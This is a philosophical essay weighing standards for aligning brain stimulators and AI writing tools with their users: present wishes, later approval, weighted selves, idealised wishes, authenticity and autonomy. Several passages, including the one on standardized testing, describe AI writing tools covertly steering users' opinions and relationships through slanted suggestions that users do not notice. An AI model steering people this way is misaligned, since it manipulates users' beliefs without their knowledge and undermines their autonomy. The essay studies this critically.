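A patient who feels no conflict is harder to judge. He may have changed his mind, as Brenda did, or the current may have both created the wish and removed the discomfort that would have made him question it. He would sincerely say the same thing in either case. Present wishes are therefore a good guide when a patient complains of being pulled in two directions, but a less reliable one when he reports no conflict.

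### Later approval

If people cannot judge a change until they have lived with it, asking them afterwards seems natural. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would consider themselves better off as a result, once they had all the relevant information and were thinking clearly.

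The philosopher L. A. Paul has shown why this is difficult when an experience changes the person who judges it. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way that no description can. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, being told that a durian smells of dead rats doesn't tell you how much you would value tasting one. Some experiences also change what a person values most, and becoming a parent is the standard example. Paul concludes that nobody can decide whether to have such an experience just by imagining the outcome and asking how much they would like it. She suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to find out who they would become.

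Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may have no single answer in such cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of a government that nudges a man into adopting a child when he would rather remain child-free. He bonds with the child and is glad he was nudged, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has steered him towards something he did not want and changed what he wants in the process.

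Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people are more likely to approve of good changes than of bad ones. In the invented figures below, one treatment is ordinary and doesn't affect the patient's mood, while the other directly improves it.

| | Approves if the change was good | Approves if it was bad | What approval does to the odds that it was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treatment | 90% | 30% | Multiplies them by 3 |
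| Mood-lifting treatment | 99% | 90% | Multiplies them by 1.1 |

Doctors learn almost nothing from a patient's approval of the mood-lifting treatment, because nearly everyone approves. They learn much more from a complaint, because 10% of patients complain about a bad change and only 1% about a good one. A complaint therefore multiplies the odds that the change was bad by ten.

Real approval is usually somewhere between these extremes. *Long-Term Satisfaction and Patient-Centered Outcomes of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2018) found that patients generally thought the operation had been the right decision and would choose it again, although their average quality-of-life scores were not significantly different from before surgery. Parkinson's disease gets worse over time, so stable scores may be a considerable success, and the patients need not have been deceiving themselves.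 Those whose scores had fallen were also less satisfied, so their approval did respond to how they were doing.

Patients' current circumstances can also bias what they remember of life before surgery, and most interview studies take place months after the operation (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2020, *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*).

People can also come to approve of their situation without electrical stimulation of the brain. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, the social theorist Jon Elster described how people's preferences can narrow to fit what is available, through a process they do not notice or control. He called such preferences *adaptive*. He distinguished this process from deliberately learning to want what one can have, and from finding out by experience that one likes something better.

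Someone who speaks through a menu of suggested replies might adapt this way. If the menu never offers a sarcastic answer, she may stop wanting to give one, and then report that the device lets her say everything she wants. An engineer could test this by giving her a slower but unrestricted way of writing for a few weeks. If she became sarcastic again, her satisfaction was partly an adaptation to the menu.

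It would be wrong to dismiss every contented user like this. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and resent being told that they have merely lowered their expectations. They often know more about their lives than the people who doubt them. Elster's argument gives designers a reason to widen people's options and see whether their wishes change, but it does not justify assuming that designers know what people really want.

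An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change. This would protect the man who did not want to adopt, but Pettigrew shows that it can still fail. In another version, the man values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. If he adopts, his mood drops, and he then values being a parent at 12 and being child-free at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting takes him from a life he would have rated at 120 to one he rates at 12. A stimulator that depressed its user could pass the same test if he still thought life without it would be even worse.

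### Giving each self a weight

Perhaps no single self should decide which wishes count. Derek Parfit once wanted above all to write poems, then lost the desire. He asked whether his past desire still gave him a reason to write them, and Carroll and colleagues borrowed this example of the reluctant poet. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit had argued that a person's earlier and later selves can be more or less closely connected psychologically, and that past commitments are less binding when the connection is weaker.

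Pettigrew builds on this idea by treating a person as something like a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self chooses on behalf of them all, using a weighted average:

value of an option = Σ (weight of each self × how highly that self rates the life the option leads to)

He thinks every self should normally get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A self that made sacrifices for the present one may deserve more. The person may give less weight to a self with whom they have little in common, but they don't have to.

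Past wishes should count for something, contrary to Brandt's view. Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise music and study, but has suddenly lost interest in music and wants to be a physicist. She got her university place partly through the work of her earlier self, who wanted to be in a band, so it is reasonable to give that self's wishes some weight. Patients with brain implants owe their earlier selves something similar, since those selves agreed to surgery for their later selves' benefit.

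To see how much depends on the weights, imagine a man with Parkinson's disease who has to choose between two settings. The strong one would nearly stop his tremor but gradually make him impatient and eager for excitement. The gentle one would leave him with some tremor and his old temperament. Three of his selves give his life on each setting a score out of 10.

| Self | Strong setting | Gentle setting |
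|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 2 | 8 |
| Now | 5 | 6 |
| In five years, after living on that setting | 9 | 5 |

The last row compares the man's two possible later selves. The one who has lived on the strong setting rates it 9, and the one who has lived on the gentle setting rates that 5. Pettigrew's rule counts only how each later self rates the life he actually has.

| Weights for before, now and later | Strong setting | Gentle setting | Choice |
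|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | Gentle |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 | Gentle |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | Strong |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Strong |

The ratings stay the same, so only the weights change the answer. If the first two selves share the remaining weight, the strong setting scores highest once the later self has more than about 47%. Pettigrew's account permits weights above and below that threshold. It gives the man useful things to think about, such as how far he recognises himself in the impatient man he would become, but it does not settle which setting his clinician should use.

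The rule can also reward a device for raising a person's ratings, as can an objective that adds up those ratings moment by moment. If the stimulation made the man ecstatic and in five years he insisted that his life deserved a 13, the rule would favour the strong setting even with equal weights, although he prefers the gentle one both before surgery and now.

Pettigrew's figures have the same effect. The man who does not want to adopt values parenthood at 8 and remaining child-free at 12, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. Even if he gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, parenthood scores 38 against 12. Remaining child-free scores higher only if the future parent gets less than a thirtieth of the total weight. Pettigrew accepts that on these figures the government may nudge the man to adopt, although he began by calling this kind of nudge illegitimate.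 This may be tolerable with parenthood, since parents do not choose how strongly they will love their children. But the rule would be dangerous if applied by a controller that could itself raise the value a person will later place on an outcome to 128.

A designer could try to prevent this by limiting every self's ratings to the same scale, such as 0 to 10. That stops the ecstatic man from claiming a 13, but it also stops a man in agony from registering that his pain is worse than anything he had imagined.

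### Idealised wishes

Another approach is to count the wishes a person would have if nothing were distorting their judgement. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton proposed that what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed and fully rational version of him would want the actual Lonnie to want. This ideal Lonnie is an adviser who understands the actual Lonnie's thirst but does not share it.

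Following the man's idealised wishes would be very attractive for a stimulator if the approach worked. The device could follow the advice he would give if he understood both his elated and his gloomy moods, without having to obey him in either one.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that there may be no single adviser of this kind. To compare two lives fully, the adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it. Some lives make complete sense only to someone with a particular character, and nobody can be both devout and sceptical at once. If the adviser experiences the lives in sequence, each will change how the next one seems, so the advice may depend on the order. Rosati also asked why an ordinary person should accept the authority of someone so unlike them.

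Her objection again raises the question of which stimulator setting a patient should judge from. Even with all the facts, a patient may find his past elation embarrassing when he is calm, and his past calm dull when he is elated.

Even the requirement to be rational is hard to apply. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who could raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 but cares so little about his future self that he would rather not. His ideal self would want the increase if caring so little is irrational, but might refuse it if this is merely his attitude to time. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that looking for a person's "purified" preferences conflicts with the finding in behavioural economics that people do not have a stable ranking of their options. Removing a person's errors may therefore not reveal a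 complete set of wishes.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for an AI that follows people's idealised wishes. He imagined Fred, who must choose between two boxes and asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity and called it *coherent extrapolated volition*. A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act on the wishes they shared.

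Yudkowsky recognised that such an extrapolation could end up far from what people want now. Fred would agree at once if somebody told him where the diamond was, but other conclusions might take him years of learning to accept, or might make no sense to him at all. People become less able to check the system's conclusions as it extrapolates further from their present wishes.

An embedded system could also make its own prediction come true, just as a user can come to prefer the sign-off an email tool supplies. If a drafting tool predicted that a man would, on reflection, want to be less close to his sister, and made his messages to her cooler, he might come to feel fine about the distance even if the prediction had been wrong.

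Idealisation works better for correcting particular, known mistakes, because this doesn't require knowing what a perfect version of the person would think about everything. A tool can tell a user that the figure in his email is wrong, and a clinician can wait until a patient has slept before asking him about a permanent change. In both cases the person can hear the reason and refuse.

### How patients' goals moved after surgery

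All of this assumes that wishes change during treatment. Kubu, Frazier and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' shifting goals for deep brain stimulation and informed consent*, tested this with 52 people who had deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, each person listed and ranked the symptoms they wanted to relieve and, separately, their behavioural goals, which were things they wanted to do or be. They also rated how severe each symptom was and how far they were from each behavioural goal. The researchers asked them to rank the goals again twice after surgery.

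Three months after the operation, 81% of patients had changed the order of their symptom goals and 77% the order of their behavioural goals. Any change of order counts, including swapping the last two goals. Three goals can be ordered in six ways, so someone who ranked them at random each time would give a different order five times in six (83%). The percentages alone therefore can't distinguish patients whose priorities changed from those whose goals had mattered about equally all along.

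Symptoms that improved tended to fall in patients' rankings. A man who ranked tremor first and now hardly shakes still cares about tremor, but he has got what he wanted, so his next problem has moved up the list. This kind of change doesn't undermine his consent to the operation, and may show that the operation worked.

The changes in behavioural goals were subtler and had no such connection with improvement. Kubu and colleagues take this to suggest that stimulation does not affect goals closer to a person's core values. That may be right, but the finding doesn't establish it. If improvement doesn't explain why 77% of people reordered these goals, the stimulation itself might, or people might have answered differently simply because they were asked twice. A comparison group waiting for surgery would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

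A patient's goals before deep brain stimulation surgery are still worth recording, partly because doctors may otherwise measure the wrong thing. Cleveland Clinic's *What Do Patients Want from DBS for Parkinson's Disease?* reports that patients' goals differ from the standard clinical measures of whether stimulation works. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named before surgery the personal characteristics they would be most unwilling to lose. Most patients kept them, and some came to show them more. Their care partners' ratings agreed, which makes it less likely that the patients' ratings simply reflected a better mood.

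Consent before surgery can therefore authorise the operation, but it is a poor basis for permanent instructions to the device. If a controller always put tremor first because the patient once did, it might keep making his speech less clear to suppress a tremor that no longer troubled him. His clinicians should expect his priorities to change, and ask about them again at three months and whenever they substantially adjust the settings.

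They could treat his list of feared losses differently from his ranking of symptoms. If he changes how he ranks tremor and stiffness, they need only make an adjustment. But if he listed patience with his grandchildren before surgery and now says he no longer cares about it, they should talk with him, preferably after some time on a lower setting and with someone present who knew him before. He may still have changed his mind for good reasons.

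## Authenticity as the standard

When a man with a stimulator stops caring about being patient with his grandchildren, he may have changed his mind on his own, or the stimulator may have caused the change. One way to express the difference is to ask whether the new attitude is really his. This suggests another alignment target, on which a system would be aligned with its user if the desires, traits and statements it helped produce were truly the user's own, regardless of which past or future self preferred them.

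Patients already talk about brain stimulation in terms of authenticity. Some describe it as "a second birth", according to *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?*, while others say they no longer feel like themselves. In *Becoming more oneself?*, de Haan and colleagues report that people treated for OCD were particularly concerned with whether they had become more or less themselves. Liking a change doesn't answer that question, because people can come closer to who they would like to be without becoming more themselves. Authenticity might therefore be a standard that a device can't meet just by making its user content.

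### Three ideas of a person's own self

In 2014 Mantione and colleagues described a man with OCD who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after he began deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Whether the passion was authentic depends on what makes a preference a person's own, and philosophers have given three main answers.

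*Essentialists* believe each person has a true self, a fairly fixed core that they have to discover. The man's passion would be authentic if a love of this music had always been part of him and his illness had kept him from it. *Existentialists* believe people create themselves by choosing, so the passion would be his if he reflected on it and embraced it. On the *coherence* view, it would be his if it fitted values he had long held. A taste in music conflicts with few values, but this one seems to have had little support from anything except the current.

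Essentialists need a way to tell which features belong to the core self. Psychologists have found that people tend to pick features they consider good, especially morally good, both in themselves and in others. A wife who says stimulation brought out her husband's real self may therefore mean little more than that she likes the result. Existentialists have a different problem. A stimulator might also change what a person embraces, and its effects would then count as authentic.

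### Feeling like oneself

*Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (Kraemer, 2011) treats authenticity as a feeling, which people report by saying things like "I feel like myself", and alienation as the opposite feeling. Kraemer re-examines the cases of three of the 29 Parkinson's patients whom Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed. One, a 38-year-old journalist, could move much better after surgery, but the improvement left her feeling alienated. Fighting the disease had given her life meaning, and now she lost interest in her work and family and said she felt like a machine. Better health made another patient, a 48-year-old accountant, feel like himself again. He said he had been asleep during his years of illness and was now going to take his life in hand.

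The interviewers set out to study "social maladjustment". Kraemer objects that this label leaves out how patients see themselves. The accountant's recovery caused serious conflict in his marriage, which looks like maladjustment from outside, but he saw the recovery as a return to his life before the disease.

Kraemer later argued that authenticity can also conflict with autonomy, using the example of the Dutch patient who chose to live on a psychiatric ward with his stimulator on. Stimulation made him incompetent to decide about his treatment but, as Kraemer interpreted the case, it also made him feel less alienated. If so, respecting his autonomy and respecting his authenticity would call for different stimulator settings.

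Richter objects that this is speculative and rests on the testimony of a single patient. The philosopher Walter Glannon had discussed the same case in terms of autonomy, and Richter warns against interpreting patients' remarks through concepts that a study did not set out to examine. If the patient really did feel more like himself when manic, his case alone would show that the two *can* conflict. But he could not get out of bed without stimulation, which gave him an obvious reason to choose it, so his choice is poor evidence that he cared about authenticity. Researchers could test Kraemer's idea more directly by assessing patients' competence at each setting and asking them whether they feel like themselves.

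Wardrope's 2013 reply to Kraemer makes a different objection, that the conflict arises only because Kraemer takes autonomy to mean competence. Wardrope thinks autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. This is partly a dispute about what "autonomy" means. Even if Wardrope is right, a clinician still has to choose between settings when a patient is competent at one and feels like himself at another.

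Feelings of authenticity are also a risky target for an automatic system because it might produce the feeling directly, just as it might produce contentment. Kraemer accepts that other people can sometimes correct a person's view of who they are, but such correction requires a standard other than the feeling.

### Values that fit together

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, offer one by developing the coherence view. They say that people value something when they believe it is good, and so believe they have a reason to pursue it. A craving is therefore not a value, since a person can crave a cigarette and see nothing good in smoking it. The true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. To decide whether a new desire belongs to it, a person would ask roughly the following:

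1. Is the desire compatible with my other values and with what I have reason to believe?
2. If it conflicts with another desire, which of them do those values and beliefs give me more reason to satisfy?
3. Did I come to hold those values through changes that made sense to me at the time?

Pugh and colleagues take much of this from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who gives three reasons for identifying the true self with values that fit together. Such values tend to last, because reasons support them. People can also defend them when challenged and feel comfortable calling them their own.

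On this account, a person can change radically and still be authentic. In *A Christmas Carol*, ghosts show the miser Scrooge that he will die alone and despised. He already thought that would be a terrible way to die, so he had a reason of his own to stop being a miser. Pugh and colleagues compare such a change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where sailors can replace any plank but have to stand on the others as they work.

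A direct change to the brain can also be authentic. Suppose a woman with anorexia agrees to electrical brain stimulation because she wants to stop caring so much about being thin. If it works, she can understand her new outlook as something she wanted, even if she has no idea how the current produced it.

### A new trait or a new value

Pugh and colleagues worry most about stimulation that changes values. They describe a 70-year-old man whose stimulator caused sexual urges he could not control. Afterwards he returned to his normal self and wished he had never had them. The urges were inauthentic, but his values hadn't changed, so he could still decide whether moving better was worth this side effect.

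Apathy is more serious because it can stop people from being moved by what they value. A patient might say he wants to continue the treatment because he no longer minds what it has done to him, but the treatment has affected the values he is using to judge it. Pugh and colleagues would give his preference much less weight, especially if he says something different with the stimulator off.

This distinction is useful for clinicians, but it is hardest to apply when people's attitudes to a new trait change along with the trait. One of the Amsterdam patients had become sloppy and, to his own surprise, did not care. The sloppiness was the new trait, and his indifference to it might mean that he now valued tidiness less, or that tidiness had only ever been one of his compulsions. To find out which, someone would have to ask him why he used to care about being tidy.

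### Whether the past matters

Nyholm and O'Neill argued in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self* (2016) that a person's true self depends on who they are at a given moment. A woman who has had severe OCD for decades might be more truly herself without her rituals, even though continuing them would fit her past better.

Pugh and colleagues reply that people can reject parts of their own past. Someone who washes her hands compulsively may have wanted to stop for years, while a successful academic may value being obsessive about details. Pugh and colleagues therefore judge authenticity by what people have valued over time, not by what they have done. They add that if only the present moment counts, people can judge their present values only by those same values.

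Pugh and colleagues respond similarly to Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, who complain that existentialist theories don't help people who are unsure which of their desires are authentic. Such people want to know what to embrace, so telling them that whatever they embrace after careful reflection will be authentic is useless. The reflection might not be authentic either. Pugh and colleagues would check the reflection against the rest of the person's character and how that character developed. They compare this to a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs, none of which serves as a foundation.

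In their response, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value*, Nyholm and O'Neill (2017) agree that coherence can guide people but say that history adds nothing to it. A person can see which of two desires better fits their present values and act on that one.

With embedded systems, though, history seems to matter. Suppose a change of voltage made a man ambitious, impatient and less concerned about his family, all in the same week. These attitudes fit together well, so he would pass a test that considered only the present. He would have to look at the past to see that none of his earlier values had given him a reason to change.

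### Anorexia as a test case

Anorexia is a difficult case for any theory of authenticity because it affects what people value. Some patients alternate between wanting treatment and caring more about extreme thinness than health.

Jacinta Tan and colleagues argue that such an extreme desire for thinness is a "pathological value" and so cannot be authentic. This rule is clear, but it gives the doctor more authority than the patient over what belongs to her true self, and many patients regard the illness as part of who they are. Pugh and colleagues would also look beyond what she says at a particular moment, asking why she wants to be thin, how this relates to the other things she cares about, and whether the beliefs behind it are true. They accept that someone who has been ill for many years may have built her whole character around thinness, and that it may then be an authentic value.

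This is hard to accept, but it may only show that authenticity is not the same as welfare, since a person can die from acting on a value that is her own. Doctors might be justified in treating her to save her life, but they should then give that as their reason rather than claim to serve her true self.

The account does not determine which values are her own if she has two complete, coherent sets, because any value she used to choose between them would belong to one of the sets. Nyholm and O'Neill suggest that the set other people would find sensible is more likely to represent her true self. Pugh and colleagues reply that it is odd to use other people's values to find out which values are a person's own, and that doing so could let paternalism in "via the back door".

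Nyholm and O'Neill then explain that a patient and her family get along more easily when they share values. They apply the idea mainly to patients whose values keep shifting, and say that respect for autonomy may still outweigh it. They also advise families to let the patient decide what the shared values mean to her. These limits are sensible, but a good relationship with her family is much stronger evidence that she would be better off with those values than that they are hers.

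### The story of a life

The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that who someone is depends on the story they tell about themselves to make sense of their life. The person must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, such as why they do what they do, and the story must broadly agree with the facts. *In Defense of Narrative Authenticity* (Leuenberger, 2020) applies a similar idea to single thoughts, feelings and actions, which it treats as authentic if they fit the person's story.

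Schechtman thinks that brain stimulation can disrupt the continuity of a person's life story. She imagines a Mr Garrison, a shy Republican who loves his job. After electrodes are implanted to treat his Parkinson's disease, he becomes an outgoing Democrat and leaves the job to work for good causes. He can't explain his new passions by his earlier beliefs and plans, because the electrodes caused them, so his story would be false if he said that he grew into them.

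Françoise Baylis, another philosopher, replies that Mr Garrison can include the operation in his story as something he agreed to and that changed him. If anything that interrupts a life story threatens a person's identity, then illness and most other major events do too, and the claim that stimulation does is trivial.

Baylis seems right that a person's story can include an electrode. But then a test based on such stories may rule out too little, a concern de Haan and colleagues also have about this kind of view. A man who became cruel after his electrode's settings were changed could truthfully say, "I had an operation and it made me harder." That would explain his cruelty but give him no reason to regard it as his own. Stories also depend on memory, so a memory aid can shape the story that a person then uses to judge the aid.

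### Asking the family

Baylis also thinks people form their identities with others, and that a person's story about themselves needs at least some acceptance from those others. Sara Goering and colleagues defend a similar *relational* view for people with psychiatric stimulators, in which family and friends help patients work out which changes fit who they are. *The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* found that relatives were vital in helping patients make sense of their new experiences, even when the changes were welcome and expected.

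Relatives can notice changes that patients miss, and they can also make up for the limits of formal tests. Thomson and colleagues point out that standard personality questionnaires were not designed to detect the changes that stimulation can cause. In a study of 27 Parkinson's patients, interviews revealed important changes that the questionnaires had missed.

But relatives may prefer the old self for reasons of their own. While the accountant was ill, his wife looked after him, ran the household and helped him hide his disease. When he began wanting to go out and meet people, she said she would rather have him as he was before, "always nice and docile". Losing both her role and the marriage she knew must have been painful. Still, her main evidence that he was no longer himself was that he no longer needed her. Her case may not be unusual, since Shaw and colleagues report that families often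 mourn familiar traits while patients feel liberated.

People tend to identify the true self with what they consider good, so a relative's opinion of who the patient really is may also be an opinion about how he ought to live. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, warns that if relatives have much say over which values are authentic, a dispute about authenticity may become a disagreement about the good life. The patient could then lose the freedom to live in a way his family thinks is wrong.

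Clinicians can reduce this danger by asking relatives what they remember, rather than whether the patient is still himself. The accountant's wife could have said whether he often went out before he became ill, and what he used to say about it. Her answer might well have supported him, and he could then have decided what to make of it.

### Which changes of personality matter

Pugh distinguishes several things people could mean when they say that a patient has become "a different person". Hardly any patient is literally replaced by somebody else, so a patient who has become outgoing still owes the money he borrowed when he was shy. On Derek Parfit's theory, literal replacement would require an enormous loss of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. On theories that identify a person with a living human animal, it could not happen while the patient was alive.

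The patient's identity may change in the everyday sense of their character, values and life story. Pugh points out that even a large change of this kind may be authentic on any of the main theories. This includes essentialism, since illness may have hidden the true self. Pugh suggests asking instead how a change affects the patient's well-being and ability to decide.

| What changes | Example | Why it matters |
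|---|---|---|
| How patients feel about themselves | The journalist feels like a machine | She may be worse off, but she can weigh this against the benefits |
| What patients do | The 70-year-old man has urges he rejects | He acts against his values, but can still use them to judge the treatment |
| What patients care about | An apathetic patient no longer minds being apathetic | His decision to continue may not reflect his own values |

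Changes in what patients care about are the most serious because doctors normally rely on patients to decide whether a side effect is acceptable. They may also be rare. Pugh notes that the OCD patients de Haan and colleagues interviewed did not seem to have fundamentally changed their values, though there is little evidence on the question. Changes of opinion with writing tools are better documented, but they are small and easy to miss.

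### An opinion that fits too well

Suppose a woman cares a lot about fairness but has no firm view on standardized testing. She writes about testing with a tool that has hidden instructions to favour it. The tool suggests that tests help universities find talented pupils from poor schools, and she thinks this is a good point. By the end she is slightly more favourable to testing, as were people in the experiments with such a tool, and she considers the suggestions balanced.

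Her opinion of tests was never part of her core, so an essentialist would have little to say about this. An existentialist would ask whether she embraces the opinion on reflection, and she does. David DeGrazia, who defends an existentialist theory, also requires that she not embrace it mainly because of influences she would find alienating if she thought about them carefully. This condition comes closer to the problem, since she might well object to the hidden instructions. But she might resent the tool and still agree with it, just as people kept their opinions after researchers told them about the bias.

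Her new opinion also passes the coherence test, because it fits with her concern for fairness. But if another tool had told her that tests give an advantage to families who can afford tutors, she might have turned against testing, and that opinion would have fitted just as well. The coherence test therefore cannot show that the tool she used determined which opinion she came to hold.

Looking at her history doesn't help much either. She changed her mind for a reason she understood and that appealed to a value she already had. The same is true of Scrooge, and the ghosts were also selective about what they showed him.

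If she explains how she came to favour tests, she will probably say that she thought about it while writing an essay. This leaves out the tool's influence, but the omission is very small, and Schechtman requires only that a life story be broadly true. Her family are unlikely to notice such a small shift in her opinion, and if they use the same tool, their opinions may have moved too.

A change this small may not matter for one opinion, but she may use the tool for years, on many subjects. Pugh and colleagues accept that people can authentically replace many or even all of their values over time, as long as each change makes sense in light of something they still value. But if the tool, rather than she, keeps proposing the changes, each may fit her other values while the tool's maker largely determines which values she ends up with.

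A tool that learns from which suggestions people accept would probably also get better at offering suggestions that pass the coherence test, wherever they lead, because people are more likely to accept a suggestion that fits what they already believe.

To find out how far the opinion is her own, the woman would need to hear what the tool left out. If she considered the argument about tutors and still favoured tests, that would be a better reason to call the opinion her own than its fit with her other values.

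## Autonomy and control as the standard

Autonomy is attractive as an alignment target because designers would judge a system by how its user's preferences formed and whether the user can still revise them, rather than by which preferences the user ends up with. Suppose a writing tool steers a woman towards favouring standardized tests, and she still favours them after hearing the case against. She has then considered what the tool left out and had a real chance to change her mind, whether or not the opinion belongs to some true self.

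A system can fail this standard without changing anybody's mind. If an email tool always helped a man finish his complaints about his brother, his opinion might stay the same, but he would become less likely to reconsider it. A system can also meet the standard while changing a person a great deal. If brain stimulation frees someone from compulsions, they may want quite different things and be much better able to choose among them.

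### Endorsing a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and take it, but one hates the craving and does not want to act on it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that a desire is a person's own when the person has a second-order preference to act on it. The unwilling addict therefore acts against his own will, while the willing addict acts on a desire that is his own, even though he could not have stopped.

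Frankfurt's test works well for the man who grabbed a waitress after an adjustment to his stimulator, since he said he also did not want to do what he was doing. But if the current had removed his reluctance too, he would resemble the willing addict, and his impulses would count as his own. The test can't distinguish an endorsement that someone reached by thinking from one that electrical stimulation produced.

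Frankfurt later argued that if people fully identify with a desire, it does not matter how they came to have it or to identify with it. This view has some merit, because upbringing also shapes people's desires and nobody chooses their upbringing. But an AI system could meet this standard by giving users a desire and then getting them to identify with it.

### Learning where a desire came from

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is autonomous depends partly on its history. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Their reflection must also be free of self-deception and of anything else that impairs it. In practice, the test is whether the person would reject the desire on learning how it arose.

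Suppose a clinician raises the voltage of a man's stimulator to treat his OCD, and by the next day he longs to sell his house and travel. He is delighted with the idea, so he passes Frankfurt's test. To apply Christman's test, someone would tell him that the longing began on the afternoon of the adjustment and fades whenever the voltage comes down. He might reply that he had the operation so that he would dare to do such things, or he might be disturbed and drop the plan. Either answer would be informative only if the current is not impairing his reflection, so his clinicians would have to find a setting at which he can think clearly. This is easier than finding the setting at which he has the right values, but it can still be difficult.

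Suppose a man writes to his sister that it would be lovely to see her at Christmas, and his email tool suggests adding "but no pressure if you're busy". He accepts because he likes to be considerate, so he easily passes Frankfurt's test. If he learned that the tool suggested the words because many people write something similar, he probably wouldn't object, since people have always picked up polite phrases from one another. But he might feel differently if he learned that he had accepted 40 such endings that year and that his sister had stopped visiting because she thought he didn't mind whether she came. His judgment depends on how much of the history he hears, so whoever summarises it can influence him.

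Christman's test also assumes that people believe what they hear about where a desire came from, but most writers in the experiments with slanted suggestions denied that the tool had influenced them.

Both tests assess only what has already happened. The man might approve of his wish to travel and of how it arose, but still have no practical way to give it up later. To give it up, he needs some control over the device.

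### What a person can hand over to a device

Richter takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig a distinction between three levels of autonomy:

- *Operational* autonomy is choosing the means to a given end, as a car's driver-assistance system does.
- *Strategic* autonomy is choosing or ranking goals within a wider aim. A self-driving car with a set destination has some of it when it takes a longer route to avoid traffic.
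- *Moral* autonomy is recognising a goal or principle as one's own reason for acting.

In Richter's view, patients can hand operational decisions almost entirely to a device that works reliably. They can hand over strategic decisions in part, as long as somebody can interrupt the device. They can't hand over moral autonomy, because a device only has dispositions to respond in certain ways, whereas a person makes commitments and answers for them. Richter's rule is that delegation is acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy, and becomes a problem when the device chooses or reorders goals in ways the patient cannot understand, assess, challenge or stop.

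A program that helps a paralysed person select letters is operational on this view. An implant for depression is harder to classify. Richter discusses an imaginary patient, Cora, whose device detects a pattern of brain activity at a funeral and stimulates her to keep her from feeling sad. This in effect treats grief as a symptom, which is a decision about goals. Richter would prefer the device to ask her first, but concedes that asking several times a day may be impractical.

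More control can also be a burden. If an implant warns a woman that an epileptic seizure is likely, she can decide whether to take medicine or stop what she is doing. But she also becomes responsible for acting safely after each warning. Richter thinks the device should intervene by itself when she has no time to decide, and that she should otherwise be able to override it.

These levels are useful for deciding where a device needs an override, but they are hard to apply to language. "No pressure if you're busy" conveys to the man's sister that seeing her matters less to him than she might have thought. A designer who treated all wording as operational would miss this, because the man was going to invite her anyway and the phrase looks like a choice of means.

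Skill in pursuing goals doesn't show that the goals are a person's own. Richter considers the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of a good person brainwashed into doing bad things. She acts intentionally and, in Richter's terms, still has operational and strategic autonomy, although most people would not hold her morally responsible. Richter says much the same of patients with implants whose personalities change. Richter argues that removing such a patient's implant would be too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for this before treatment.

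### A map of agency

Cora first appeared in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines agency as the capacity to carry out one's intentions in the world, and links four ethical concerns to abilities that a person with a brain device needs. It also outlines an interview for patients. The questions below are slightly reworded.

| Dimension | Ability | Sample question |
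|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Controlling intended actions | Do you sometimes feel that you share control with the device? |
| Privacy | Negotiating who has access to one's thoughts, body and decisions | Do you have an active say in who gets information about you? |
| Authenticity | Connecting one's past, present and future selves | Can you shape the person you are and want to be? |
| Trust | Relying on one's own senses and judgement | Do you trust yourself when you use the device? |

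The map is meant to show how solving one problem can create another. In a second imaginary case, Rachel has a robotic arm that sends sensations of touch to her brain. She shakes a visitor's hand and he cries out in pain, although the arm registered a gentle grip. She no longer knows whether to trust the arm or her ears. The arm's records might settle who was responsible, but then other people would inspect data about her.

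Schönau and colleagues hold that agency comes before autonomy, because people must be able to act before anyone can ask whether they govern themselves. Richter argues that autonomy has to come first, because a person's movement counts as an action only if the person can take a position on it. Otherwise it is like iron rusting or sugar dissolving, which are not actions. Richter also objects that Schönau and colleagues mix up two meanings of autonomy, independence and self-determination.

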